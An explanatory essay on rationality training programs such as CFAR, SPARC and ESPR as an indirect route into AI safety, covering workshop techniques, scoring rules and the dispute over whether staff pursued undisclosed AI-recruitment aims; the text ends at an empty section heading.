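# Teaching general rationality skills as an indirect route into AI safety

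## The programs and the dispute about them

Rationality training teaches practical methods for forming accurate beliefs, making plans and changing habits. Since 2011 a small group of organisations, several of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, has offered it to adults and to mathematically gifted teenagers. The founders wanted to make people better thinkers, and at least some also hoped that a few participants would go on to work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. People have argued about that hope for most of the programs' history.

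### AI risk and the people who worried about it

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The concern is usually about systems more capable than people. If engineers do not know how to align such a system's goals with human goals (researchers call this the alignment problem), it may pursue other goals, and nobody may be able to stop it. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to prevent this.

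Anna Salamon, who joined the field in 2008 and later led the main rationality program, estimates in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that AI safety work in 2008 amounted to about five full-time jobs, spread over perhaps twenty people. She remembers feeling cut off from nearly everyone else because the danger "somehow couldn't register" with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on the subject, also found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, according to a New York Times article quoted in Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. In 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this problem.

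Part of the difficulty was that the machines did not exist, so nobody could test a claim about them, and a mistaken opinion had no consequences for the person who held it. Still, the diagnosis was bold, because it assumed that listeners lacked skill in reasoning, when they might have reasoned well enough and found the arguments weak.

### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that aligning such a system would be a problem, and the institute changed course. Between 2006 and 2012 he wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and the community blog LessWrong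 grew out of them. MIRI describes those posts as part of his "field-building", meaning efforts to bring people, money and institutions into a field of research. The idea that teaching reasoning might bring people into AI safety is therefore older than any of the workshops. MIRI now argues that all AI development should stop until someone solves the alignment problem.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of this circle. In spring 2011 Salamon announced a week-long "minicamp" on rationality, "awesomeness" and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). The title of the 2012 minicamps dropped existential risk. The organisers incorporated in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and took the present name a year later. MIRI provided the original funding, as the New York Times Magazine reported in its 2016 profile, *The Happiness Code*.

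Three related programs come up repeatedly in the dispute. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free camp of about ten days for roughly 30 students with a talent for mathematics and science. Its staff have run it every year since 2012, according to their funding appeal on Manifund, *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), for students aged 16 to 19, began as a copy of SPARC, according to the EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality*, and moved from CFAR to its own organisation in 2019. The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which MIRI and CFAR ran together from 2018 to early 2020, were free four-day events where technically skilled adults thought about AI risk.

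### What happens at a workshop

CFAR's main program is the mainline workshop, a general course open to applicants from any field. For most of its history, the workshop included no classes on AI. Applicants first have an interview, which usually takes 10 to 15 minutes. The workshop lasts 4.5 days, from Wednesday evening to Sunday night or Monday morning. About 25 participants share a large house with a dozen or so staff and volunteers, and most sleep in shared rooms. Scheduled activities run from after breakfast until 9 p.m. or later, and CFAR warns prospective applicants to expect more than 12 hours of classes and conversation a day. Participants have ranged in age from 18 to over 70, with a median of 25.

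From 2012 to 2020 the workshop cost $3,900. CFAR now charges between $1,900 and $4,900 depending on income, including room and board, and offers a refund to anyone who leaves dissatisfied.

*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* describes an attendee's time at the January 2026 workshop near Austin, Texas. Each class had one instructor and six to ten students. The better classes opened with about 20 minutes of practical examples, and students then practised in pairs with a worksheet for 40 minutes. Classes filled around six hours of the day, and group activities took up further time. In one activity, "comfort zone expansion", people did odd things or things they had been putting off. In another, circles of three talked over their problems under blankets in a cabin, and some people cried. The attendee gained most from talking through a research problem with instructors, which saved about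 20 hours, but acknowledged that the same advice was probably available elsewhere.

Some of the techniques come from academic psychology. Trigger-action plans, for example, tie an intended action to a specific cue and closely resemble what psychologists call implementation intentions. CFAR developed other techniques itself.

Goal Factoring is for decisions that look like a choice between two unsatisfactory options. The *Goal Factoring* chapter in CFAR's handbook gives the example of Valentine Smith, a co-founder, who was teaching, writing dissertations and commuting between two cities, and had begun to resent the hours he spent grading.

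1. Choose an action that is frequent or costly, or whose purpose has become unclear. Smith chose grading.
2. Prepare to accept any answer, including the answer that the action is worth keeping.
3. Break the action down into the goals it serves. Smith listed feedback for his students and a check on his own teaching, and also less noble goals such as looking competent. He then imagined a button that would deliver everything on the list without his grading a single paper. He found himself hesitating to press it, took this as a sign that the list was incomplete, and added two more goals.
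4. Brainstorm other ways of reaching each goal, however silly. Smith considered paying a grader, assigning grades at random and dealing with the complaints, and letting students grade themselves.
5. Picture the new plan in operation, ask what would go wrong, and revise it.

Smith ended up with a test in which students worked on a problem in black pen for about ten minutes, then switched to red pen and corrected their own work against a solution on the board. According to the handbook, this met all of his goals with much less effort.

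Double Crux is a technique for two people who disagree. *Double Crux*, by Duncan Sabien, defines a crux as an underlying belief that supports a conclusion, so that a person who gave up the belief might give up the conclusion too. The two people begin by finding something they disagree about, such as whether schools should require uniforms. They make the question specific by defining their terms and looking for test cases. Each then lists his or her own cruxes and compares them with the other's, looking for a statement that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind. Suppose they settle on "uniforms prevent bullying". They imagine that it is true and then that it is false, to check whether their views on uniforms would change. If not, they search again. They have succeeded when both agree that schools should require uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should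 not if they don't, because they have then reduced their disagreement about policy to a question that research could answer.

The handbook rates the evidence for Goal Factoring as "anecdotally strong" and for Double Crux as "preliminary/tentative", and Sabien adds that Double Crux has not yet been formally studied. One reader objected in the comments that two people who know no medicine can spend an evening looking for cruxes about whether a surgeon is cutting correctly, when they should be reading a book on surgery. People who know little about AI could make the same mistake when they disagree about it.

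Neither exercise mentions AI, but both ask people to reopen questions they had considered closed, and Goal Factoring can be applied to a career as easily as to a stack of exams. *What's going on at CFAR?* lists as one of the workshop's strengths that guests became able, at least briefly, to consider changing things they had taken for granted, including their career paths. Critics worry that guests did this in a house where some of the staff already had a career in mind for them.

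### Scale, pause and restart

According to Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020. Total attendance at its multi-day programs was about 1,900, counting repeat visits, so the number of individuals is lower. These figures are small for eight years of work, and CFAR's claim to influence rests on what a minority of participants did next. Salamon writes that some went to work at MIRI and others helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies.

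The pandemic stopped the workshops in 2020, and CFAR announced a sabbatical that June. It was mostly dormant for about five years, apart from four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. Mainline workshops resumed in California in November 2025, with part-time staff and a partly new curriculum, and the Austin workshop followed in January. In June 2026, in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, the organisers announced another workshop for 30 September to 4 October. On 3 December, in a second announcement with the same title, Davis Kingsley and pregreene (2026) gave the dates of the next one as 23 to 27 March 2027, in the San Francisco Bay Area.

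### By-product, stated aim, unstated aim

"The AI connection" of these programs can be any of three things, which call for different judgments, but people who argue about the programs often speak of it as a single thing.

Concern about AI may be a by-product of rationality training. In this case, staff teach people to think but do not select, teach or steer them with AI in mind, and some participants later take up AI safety because their own thinking led them there. Salamon describes the restarted CFAR this way, writing that its staff do not work backwards from a wish to recruit for AI safety or to persuade anyone about AI policy. If that description is accurate, any participant in the 2026 workshops who ends up in the field will have done so as a by-product of the training.

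Some programs also state openly that concern about AI is one of their aims, so applicants can read about it before deciding to come. The workshops for computer scientists are the clearest case. MIRI's page *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* offers both rationality material and AI topics, and seeks people who are enthusiastic about spending time on AI risk. *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* likewise advertises ESPR's sister camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning, to students interested in artificial intelligence.

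Salamon's recollections of the earlier mainline workshops come close to describing an unstated aim, one that staff pursue without participants knowing. She writes that she was frightened about AI risk all the time, that she attended the workshops partly to "make progress" on it, and that the participants she thought most worth attention were largely those who might do good AI safety work, give money or help build the community. Sabien, who worked at CFAR until 2019, goes further in a comment on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. He charges that certain staff had agendas, "often not made explicit", that could put a participant's interests second or third, although he thinks this caused no trouble for at least 95 percent of participants. Salamon rejects the charge that staff neglected basic honesty and care. SPARC raises a similar question. A former student writes in *SPARC applications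 are now live* that people around CFAR started the camp to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. An early announcement described it as a camp on "math and rationality".

Career outcomes cannot show which of the three was at work, because a participant might join MIRI a year after a workshop under any of them. Telling them apart requires knowing what the staff intended and what the participant knew, both of which can vary between instructors and from year to year within a single organisation. An aim can also be open to one audience and hidden from another. Most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people who gave because they expected CFAR to help with AI risk, and those donors may have understood its purpose better than some participants did.

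In December 2016, the month in which Salamon published *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Stephanie Zolayvar (2016) opened a discussion on the website Arbital about the change. Salamon replied that the organisation ought to stand for "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but added that she had not yet found a way to say it clearly. The phrase can be read as making the reduction of existential risk either a hoped-for by-product of teaching rationality or the aim of teaching it. Much of the later argument is about whether a position between the two is possible.

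### Four positions

Defenders of the programs believe that AI risk is real and serious, and that people who learn to reason well tend to see this without being pushed. They therefore consider teaching reasoning an honest way to help. Critics accuse the programs of bait-and-switch, saying they attract people with an offer of better thinking to recruit them to a cause. Supporters of cause neutrality want training that favours no particular problem, because teachers who have already decided which problem matters most will be tempted to keep the methods that support their choice. Supporters of open recruitment think that anyone who wants more AI safety researchers should say so in the advertisement and teach AI safety. Any of the last three positions is compatible with accepting the defenders' view of the danger of AI.

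## The defense: good reasoning leads people to AI risk on its own

Defenders have mostly made their argument in pieces, in blog posts and replies to comments. Anna Salamon's essays of 2016 contain most of the pieces, and in order they run as follows:

1. The case for AI risk is hard to weigh, and people misjudge it because of reasoning errors that others can identify.
2. General training in reasoning makes those errors less common.
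3. A person who reasons better will accept the case if it is sound and reject it if it is not.
4. A teacher who wants people to reach the right view of AI therefore need not argue for one, and can simply teach them to reason.

None of the four steps assumes that AI is dangerous. A teacher could follow them all and still be wrong about AI, and better reasoners would then correct the teacher. But the hope that training will bring people into AI safety also assumes that the case for AI risk is sound. Donors who gave to CFAR because of AI made the same assumption.

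### The errors defenders have in mind

Scope insensitivity is a bias in which concern about a harm barely grows with its size. A person might pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The case for AI risk depends heavily on the size of the harm, since a one percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who reacts only to how vivid a harm is will give that number little weight.

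Another habit is dismissing a claim because it sounds absurd. The idea of machines escaping human control resembles a film plot, so a listener may reject it without examining the argument. This habit saves time because most strange claims are false, but it also leads people to reject the ones that are true.

People can also say they believe something without it changing what they expect. Someone may agree that AI could end civilisation but keep the same plans and predictions for the next twenty years. Yudkowsky advised people to make each belief "pay rent" by asking what it leads them to expect. In *Why CFAR's Mission?*, Salamon (2016) lists this among the habits she picked up from his posts and from the people around him, along with using arithmetic to check one belief against another. CFAR still describes its subject in similar terms, asking on its website which blindspots cause even "unusually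 moral and capable" people to overlook "giant, glaring problems".

Errors in reasoning can also push people toward concern about AI. In a discussion of CFAR's plans in December 2016, one commenter suggested that AI researchers have a motive to dismiss the danger, because acknowledging it would mean admitting that their own work might be harmful. Another replied that AI safety researchers have the opposite motive, because their work would be pointless if there were no danger. If both are right, better reasoning should make people's views of AI more accurate, but nobody can say in advance whether it will make them more or less concerned.

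### Why train people and not just recruit them

Salamon thought the simpler approach, finding people who already reason well and telling them about AI, was worth doing but insufficient. She began with an example about sweeping floors. Someone with one floor to sweep can hire anybody who can sweep. Someone with 250 floors needs to hire somebody energetic who notices what works and gets faster. With 10<sup>25</sup> floors, no sweeper will ever finish, and the only hope is a wholly new method, which probably takes accurate beliefs about the world to find. She placed AI risk in this last group.

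Salamon then argued that thinking skill can grow. Mathematics students acquire a maturity that is separate from the theorems they learn, and programmers find their eighth language much easier than their first. She granted that the same claim about "sanity skill" was less obvious. She supported it with her own experience, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on training forecasters, and the similar advice she found in successful people such as the physicist Richard Feynman. But when a reader asked what CFAR's students had worked out with their new skills, she knew of no notable discoveries.

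Her case against relying on recruitment started from how few people were working effectively on the world's largest problems. She reasoned that anyone with enormous skill, competence and concern for others would already be doing so, because they would find the problem and then a way to help. She had come across existential risk partly by luck, but she knew that some people reason their own way to the idea, and she thought that skill could replace much of the luck. She concluded that there could be no more people with this combination of traits than the few already at work, so training would have to produce more.

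One commenter objected that having a large effect on the world also takes luck and a talent for persuading people who are not thinking rationally, and that practice in careful thought may make such persuasion harder. The inference is also circular, because a shortage of people working on AI risk is evidence of a shortage of good reasoners only if good reasoners would decide that AI risk deserves their time.

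### A research problem without answers to copy

On 3 December 2016 Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR's aim was now explicitly AI safety. She wrote that CFAR cared a great deal about AI safety and about improving the odds that "humanity reaches the stars". It believed that "our collective epistemology", meaning how well people form beliefs together, limited such efforts more than the number of people who endorsed AI safety or acted on it. CFAR would therefore try to improve individual thinking and the social habits that let people think together, among the fairly small groups already tackling existential risk. A footnote explains that "we believe" described how the organisation would act, and that individual staff members could disagree.

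Salamon said CFAR would focus on three groups: people in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem and wanted to think better, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works. She expected these people to improve humanity's chances of survival the most per dollar CFAR spent. She also asked readers whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who had them.

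She admitted that it was tempting for CFAR to try to get everyone else to replace their theories about AI safety strategy with its own favourites. Her practical reason for holding back was that making AI safe is a research problem and "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." Spreading an established answer, such as that smoking causes cancer, helps even people who cannot follow the evidence. But if a field is still looking for its answer, a thousand people repeating the current best guess bring it no closer, and they may drown out someone who notices a mistake in that guess.

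Salamon's argument is persuasive about technical research and strategy, but less so about the simpler claim that advanced AI is dangerous. Anyone can repeat that claim in a sentence, and Salamon considered it well enough supported to build a mission on. Her argument gives CFAR a reason not to tell researchers how to solve the problem, but much less reason not to tell newcomers that the problem exists.

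### Brier boosting and signal boosting

Salamon called spreading one's own opinions "signal boosting" and spreading general thinking skill "Brier boosting". The second name comes from the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each claim and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible.

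Suppose three students hear ten surprising claims, one of which is true. A persuasive teacher has taught the first to believe whatever the teacher presents, the second doubts every claim equally, and the third can tell which claim is true.

| Student's answers | Error on the true claim | Error on each false claim | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all ten | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 10% to all ten | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
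| 90% to the true claim, 10% to the rest | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose students estimate the probability of ten claims, only one of which is true. A student who says 90 percent to everything is right about the true claim, which will please a recruiter if that claim is AI risk, but wrong about the other nine. A student who says 10 percent to everything earns a good score without knowing which claim is true, and has no more reason to look into AI than into the nine false ones. The defense only works if training teaches people to tell true claims from false ones. A course that only made students less gullible would not do that, even if their scores improved a lot.

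Readers with mathematical training disliked the name. JonahSinick, commenting on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so nobody should want to boost one. His more substantial complaint was that the score handles small probabilities badly. If four people give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.000001, and the event happens, the Brier penalties of the first two differ by 0.11 and those of the last two by only about 0.02. Yet the first two made nearly the same forecast, while the fourth was far more wrong than the third.

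He preferred a logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the first two people's scores differ by 0.22 and the last two people's by 9.2. The choice of score matters for AI risk because one person may put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and another at one in a million, and the Brier score would hardly distinguish them even if the catastrophe happened.

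The Brier score also changes when a forecaster words the same prediction differently. If a forecaster gives a basketball player a 90 percent chance on each of three free throws and all three go in, the three predictions add 0.03 to the total. If the forecaster instead multiplies the chances and gives 72.9 percent to "all three go in", that single prediction adds 0.073. The logarithmic penalty is the same either way.

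Salamon answered that the name was only a pun. She meant that improving people's accuracy is better than promoting some view X, "for basically any value of 'X'". Another commenter, sarahconstantin, observed that helping people find the truth without telling them what to believe is already called the Socratic method.

### What the teacher may and may not do

Nine days later, in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, Salamon promised that staff would give students all the information the students would want, including information that staff thought misleading or likely to lead to the "wrong" conclusions. They would also introduce students to skilled thinkers regardless of those thinkers' opinions, and would avoid any method that would work less well if students knew how it worked.

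A reader illustrated the first promise with two people who disagree about politics. Alice favours high taxes and a strong safety net, and Bob favours neither. When Bob asks Alice what she knows about a policy, she may be tempted to give him only the evidence for her own side. She could instead give him all the relevant evidence she has, or the evidence that someone with his assumptions would find credible. The reader took Salamon to be promising the second option or even the third, and Salamon agreed, or at least said that CFAR would seriously attempt it.

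Keeping these promises takes more than silence about AI, because a teacher who never argues for AI risk can still tilt a class through the choice of examples and guests. One commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* doubted that good intentions would be enough, and expected an organisation with an explicit AI aim to put more pressure on people to accept the community's view. Another, who had greatly enjoyed a CFAR workshop that May, fully supported rationality as a project but was "super skeptical" of much of MIRI's work on AI. A recruiter would count that person as a failure, but the defense has to allow for such people, because it is only a claim that good reasoners will judge the case on its merits.

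### Reason as an asymmetric weapon

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a more general form of the defense in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay about American and British politics. He was answering writers who had concluded that facts do not persuade people and that campaigners should turn to stories and emotional appeals. Alexander called such methods symmetric weapons because they work equally well for either side. A health agency can film a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, a tobacco company can film one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos, and the side with the better film-makers wins.

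Scott Alexander calls reasoned debate an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, the side that is right will have better evidence. In his example, a psychiatrist named Sally has a patient who believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. He is also an important politician who might be able to have her committed. Sally proposes that they both take the medication, and he agrees because he thinks it will cure her. The medication works on whichever of them is deluded. People who disagree about AI could likewise agree to rationality training, each expecting it to change the other's mind, but only if the teacher also applies the training to their own beliefs.

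Alexander set demanding conditions for a conversation that could change minds. Both people must want the conversation and hope to learn from it, they must respect each other and keep to one subject, and no audience should be judging who wins. Even then, he thought minds changed only a little at a time.

In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Alexander later raised the possibility that on some questions more thought takes people further from the truth before it brings them back. This happens when the easy arguments favour one answer and the hard arguments favour another. At 15 he thought that minimum wages obviously helped the poor. At 20 he thought that elementary economics showed they hurt the poor, and at 25 that newer studies supported his first view. At 30 he was confused. His larger example was British intellectuals around 1900, who moved toward socialism as they learned more economics, decades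 before the best arguments against central planning existed.

If AI risk is a question of this kind, people's opinions may get worse for a time as their reasoning improves, and a student who improves a little over four and a half days could end up further from the truth. Nobody, whether newly convinced or newly sceptical, can tell by introspection whether they are at that stage.

### The Future of Life Institute

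The defenders' best example is the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found after attending CFAR workshops. The institute brought leading AI researchers together with Elon Musk at a conference in Puerto Rico, and Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety. One commenter on *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* argued that the institute had changed the whole field, and that it could do so because its leaders had attended CFAR and CFAR had inspired many of the institute's volunteers.

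Tegmark told CFAR that it had been "instrumental in the birth" of the institute and that four of the five co-founders were alumni. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, which explains a 2016 grant of $1,035,000, also credits the workshops with a significant role in the founding. But Open Philanthropy based this on Tegmark's comments and conversations with CFAR, so it adds little independent support.

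The influence looks real, but it is less clear what kind of influence it was. Tegmark said that seeing so many talented, idealistic people who wanted a more rational world had given him confidence that the institute could succeed. He was praising the people at the workshops, and he did not mention any error in his thinking about AI that a class had corrected. Open Philanthropy also valued the workshops mainly for connecting people to the effective altruism community, which a conference or a dinner can do too. To support the claim that better reasoning leads people to AI risk, the example would have to include someone who dismissed the danger, learned to think differently, and then took it seriously.

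### People who needed no training

Some people accept the argument for AI risk as soon as they hear it. Salamon recalled wanting to teach Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, partly because she thought people needed it to follow that argument. One reader disagreed, having concluded that the danger was real and near immediately after reading a short story about postage stamps some fifteen years earlier, while knowing nothing about Bayes. The reader had also met "quite dim" people who understood the argument immediately, and very clever people who could find no flaw in it but still could not take it seriously.

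If that is typical, lack of skill is not the obstacle. The reader suspected that indifference to social pressure, or even a taste for being contrary, is what matters, and suggested looking for people who already have this trait and are right, instead of trying to create them. Defenders can answer that training might help clever people who see no flaw in the argument but do nothing about it, since their error is close to believing something only in words.

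They can also answer that instant agreement is poor evidence of good judgment. The same reader reported being convinced just as immediately on hearing about global warming, overpopulation, asteroids, animal suffering and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Several of those concerns are well founded, but a person who is convinced by every startling argument, like the student who says 90 percent to all ten claims, will be right about AI only if the argument about AI happens to be correct.

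### Knowledge of AI against general skill

Another commenter on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* asked why anybody would expect the people best placed to make AI safe to be short of rationality. Those people would have to know a great deal about AI, and learning a hard subject well already takes good thinking. The commenter argued that knowledge of a field matters far more than general skill, and that if AI safety needed more philosophy, AI experts should work with philosophers, the way hospitals handle medical ethics.

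A defender replied that expertise does not guarantee that people will apply what they know to their own decisions, and cited a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told about himself. Kahneman, who helped discover the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, was once writing a textbook on judgment with a team of experts. They guessed that they would finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that around 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and that none had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

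The next reply pointed out that the story is awkward for both sides. If the man who discovered a bias could not escape it, teachers of rationality may not be able to free their students from it either. The defender answered that learning about a bias might make people less prone to it without making them immune. That is reasonable, but the story contains no evidence that learning about a bias helps even that much.

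CFAR's new focus partly answered the objection, because the first group on Salamon's list was people already working in AI, who would be adding general rationality skills to their knowledge of the field. The mainline workshop, however, took applicants from any background. Open Philanthropy thought AI safety needed more people with machine learning experience. It saw some risk that CFAR would mainly attract people without that experience, and was highly uncertain how valuable such recruits would be.

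## The charge of bait-and-switch, and what participants were told

The defense depends on honest teaching, and students can judge a teacher's honesty only if they have some idea of what the teacher hopes to get from them. Critics say that CFAR advertised better thinking, used its workshops to look for people who could work on AI safety, and left participants to find that out for themselves. This was a bait-and-switch only if the offer differed from CFAR's real purpose and participants would have chosen differently with full information. CFAR changed its description of itself several times between 2011 and 2025, so the charge fits some years much better than others.

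### Whom CFAR could have misled

Participants spent four and a half days discussing their careers and private problems with CFAR's staff, and most paid to do so. An instructor hoping to find mathematicians for MIRI might still give good advice to a participant who asks whether to leave a job in finance, but the participant can't take that hope into account without knowing about it. Participants with nothing to offer AI safety have a different grievance. Salamon admits in *What’s going on at CFAR?* that she took little interest in guests with unfamiliar practical skills or ways of doing research, because she was "too tired to really see or care about such".

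Donors who wanted to spread clear thinking may have paid for AI recruitment, while those who gave because of AI may have paid for hobbyists to socialize. Most of the money came from the second group, so the complaint about funding AI recruitment applies only to the donors who gave the rest.

A few employees had joined to build an organisation that favoured no cause. They had more to lose than anyone who attended a long-weekend workshop, because they had given CFAR years of work and vouched for it to other people.

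The most damaging evidence for the charge comes from people who wanted CFAR to keep its neutral label. Salamon reports in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* that several people told her CFAR should stay cause-neutral precisely because AI safety was incredibly important, and an explicit focus on it might put off some potential participants. They may have meant only that sceptics make a workshop better, but a sceptic who learned of the advice afterwards could fairly say that it treated neutrality as bait. Salamon heard this advice in the days after she announced CFAR's focus on AI in December 2016, and she kept the new focus.

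### The first camps, 2011 and 2012

The title of the May 2011 minicamp included the words "existential risk", so anyone who read it would have seen the connection. People still came with different hopes. A lawyer who attended a 2011 minicamp wrote five years later that they had looked forward to rationalist tycoons, Olympians, mayors and DJs, and were very disappointed to see some happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes instead.

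The organisers dropped existential risk from the title of the 2012 camps, but Salamon recalls that the camps were still legally part of MIRI and included a class or two on AI safety. She may be slightly wrong about the legal position, since the corporation that became CFAR had existed since July 2011, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. MIRI's link to CFAR was public in any case. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, announced CFAR's new name in a progress report on 8 May 2012, three days before the first of that year's camps. An earlier LessWrong post had said that the institute wanted to spin off a separate rationality organisation, which would produce material for local meetups, schools and colleges.

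A regular reader of LessWrong would have known all this. Someone who came on a friend's recommendation might have first encountered the subject of AI in class, where it would at least have been discussed openly.

### AI leaves the program, 2012 to 2015

The record is worst for the next few years. A commenter told Salamon they did not know how open CFAR had been about mixing rationality training with AI safety "evangelism". She replied that transparency "varied by year" and that the mix differed by staff member and by program. After the 2012 camps, she wrote, the staff "kinda dropped" AI from the official program. AI safety remained a substantial motive for her, though she thought Julia Galef, then CFAR's president, and some others did not share it. It showed mostly in her attempts to keep control of the organisation, her wish to have subjects such as Bayes' rule in the curriculum, and decisions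 about whom to admit.

An applicant could not have seen any of this. The admissions decisions matter most, since some people were in a general course on thinking partly because a staff member thought they might be useful for AI safety.

In its early years, CFAR described its work to the public in much broader terms. Its website promised to turn "cognitive science into cognitive technology" and to help people decide well about their health, families and jobs. It asked donors to give young rationalists the tools for good decisions about their own lives and about "the economic, political and technological future of our society". Salamon's founding principles listed competence, accurate beliefs and "do-gooding", which included watching for projects that might help a great deal. Only someone already worried about AI would have thought to look for that concern in these phrases, though they could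 have found it there.

At MIRI, Yudkowsky was more direct about how the two organisations divided the work. He told a funder in October 2013 that MIRI's tactics were to run workshops for researchers and, as far as it could, to leave the "community growth stuff" to CFAR (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). This is good evidence of what MIRI's founder wanted from CFAR, but weaker evidence of what CFAR's staff had agreed to do, since by Salamon's account they disagreed among themselves.

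In 2015 AI again became an explicit subject, in separate programs. In April CFAR announced a summer program for MIRI on LessWrong, and it ran the program for nearly three weeks that July. Open Philanthropy later understood it to have been fairly successful at finding staff for MIRI. The Future of Life Institute also recommended a grant of $111,757 to CFAR for a workshop for 45 promising AI students. In January 2016 the New York Times Magazine profile traced Salamon's work on rationality back to her concern about AI risk.

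CFAR's AI connection was public by the start of 2016, so the claim that CFAR hid it until that December is mistaken. But customers should not have to find a magazine profile to learn what a seller is hoping for, and the mainline workshop still did not cover AI.

### The announcement of December 2016

When Salamon announced the focus on AI safety in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, she left readers unsure how much had changed. One commenter complained that even the title looked like "CFAR's new focus: AI Safety", and another admitted they had read it that way until then. After talking to visitors at an open house, Salamon had added a clarification that began "Even though our aim is explicitly AI Safety". She deleted it when a reader objected to the framing, which removed the plainest statement of CFAR's aim from the post, but she copied the old text into a comment so that people could still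 see it.

Salamon had the same difficulty two weeks later on Arbital, where *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) invited people to discuss the change. She first wished for a "wrong question button". When Eric Rogstad asked whether she found the statement misleading as worded, she answered that it was hard to reply to because it pushed people into arguing about whether it was true when they ought to be asking what it meant. A person deciding whether to buy a place at a workshop does need to know whether the organisation is neutral, even if her complaint may be fair about a debating site.

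Timothy Chu thought the new focus was worth trying but saw damage to CFAR's brand as the main danger. If AI proved "toxic" for the name, he suggested, the same people could start a new program under a different one, and the public might not remember or care who they were. His suggestion illustrates the critics' worry well, though it was one commenter's idea and isn't evidence that CFAR planned to do this.

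The reactions to the announcement are the closest available evidence from people who might have been misled. The participant who had enjoyed a workshop that May while doubting MIRI's work wrote in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that part of the reason for going was that CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". This person was uncomfortable with any social association with AI safety and expected that others were too. Yet the participant already knew that the two organisations shared staff and an office, and did not regret having gone. The comment therefore shows that the neutral label attracted at least one person whom an AI label might have kept away, but not that CFAR misled them.

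Salamon said the general workshops would continue, at least for now, because CFAR valued having an independent community of people interested in rationality and still needed the fees for part of its budget. From then on, people who paid for a general course were helping to fund an organisation with a declared interest in AI safety. Their fees had done much the same before December 2016, but CFAR had not yet declared that interest.

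Two donors objected in the comments on the follow-up post. The lawyer from the 2011 minicamp expected to stop making modest annual donations. Even before CFAR dropped its neutral description, the other donor had been giving less than he or she might have, because CFAR "seemed to be biased in the causes they pushed for". This donor now refused to give "even 1 cent", but offered to support a neutral institute more generously than CFAR if anyone founded one.

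CFAR also got some credit for its openness. A reader who thought AI safety unimportant wrote in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, "Happy you're being explicit about your goals but I don't like them." Another felt "a lot of relief" at the new transparency but worried that CFAR would find it harder to draw people to the Bay Area. This reader summed up CFAR's old appeal as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk," which was meant kindly but also describes what critics object to.

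### The two colleagues

Salamon's clearest admission was about staff. In a footnote to the follow-up post, she wrote that she had "goofed this up historically in several instances", above all with "Val and Julia" (Valentine Smith and Julia Galef), who had joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed most such failures of integrity on poor planning rather than "strategic deviousness", and compared them to telling a friend that a project will be done by Tuesday and then not doing it.

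The comparison to a missed deadline is too gentle. A friend waiting for a project knows on Wednesday that it is late, whereas Smith and Galef could work for years without knowing that one of the organisation's leaders had a different purpose in mind for it. Salamon also recalls that her concern about AI led her to try to keep control of CFAR, which forgetfulness doesn't explain well. She may well not have meant to deceive anybody, but wanting control for a reason her colleagues didn't share was a choice, unlike most missed deadlines.

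Galef's and Smith's views of it are less clear. Galef stepped down as president at the end of 2016 and began a project to help decision-makers reason more accurately, which Salamon had said would have no opinions on AI. The timing is suggestive but does not establish her reasons. Smith was still teaching for CFAR in January 2018, and in late 2025 Salamon wrote that CFAR was considering bringing him back.

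### What the follow-up post promised

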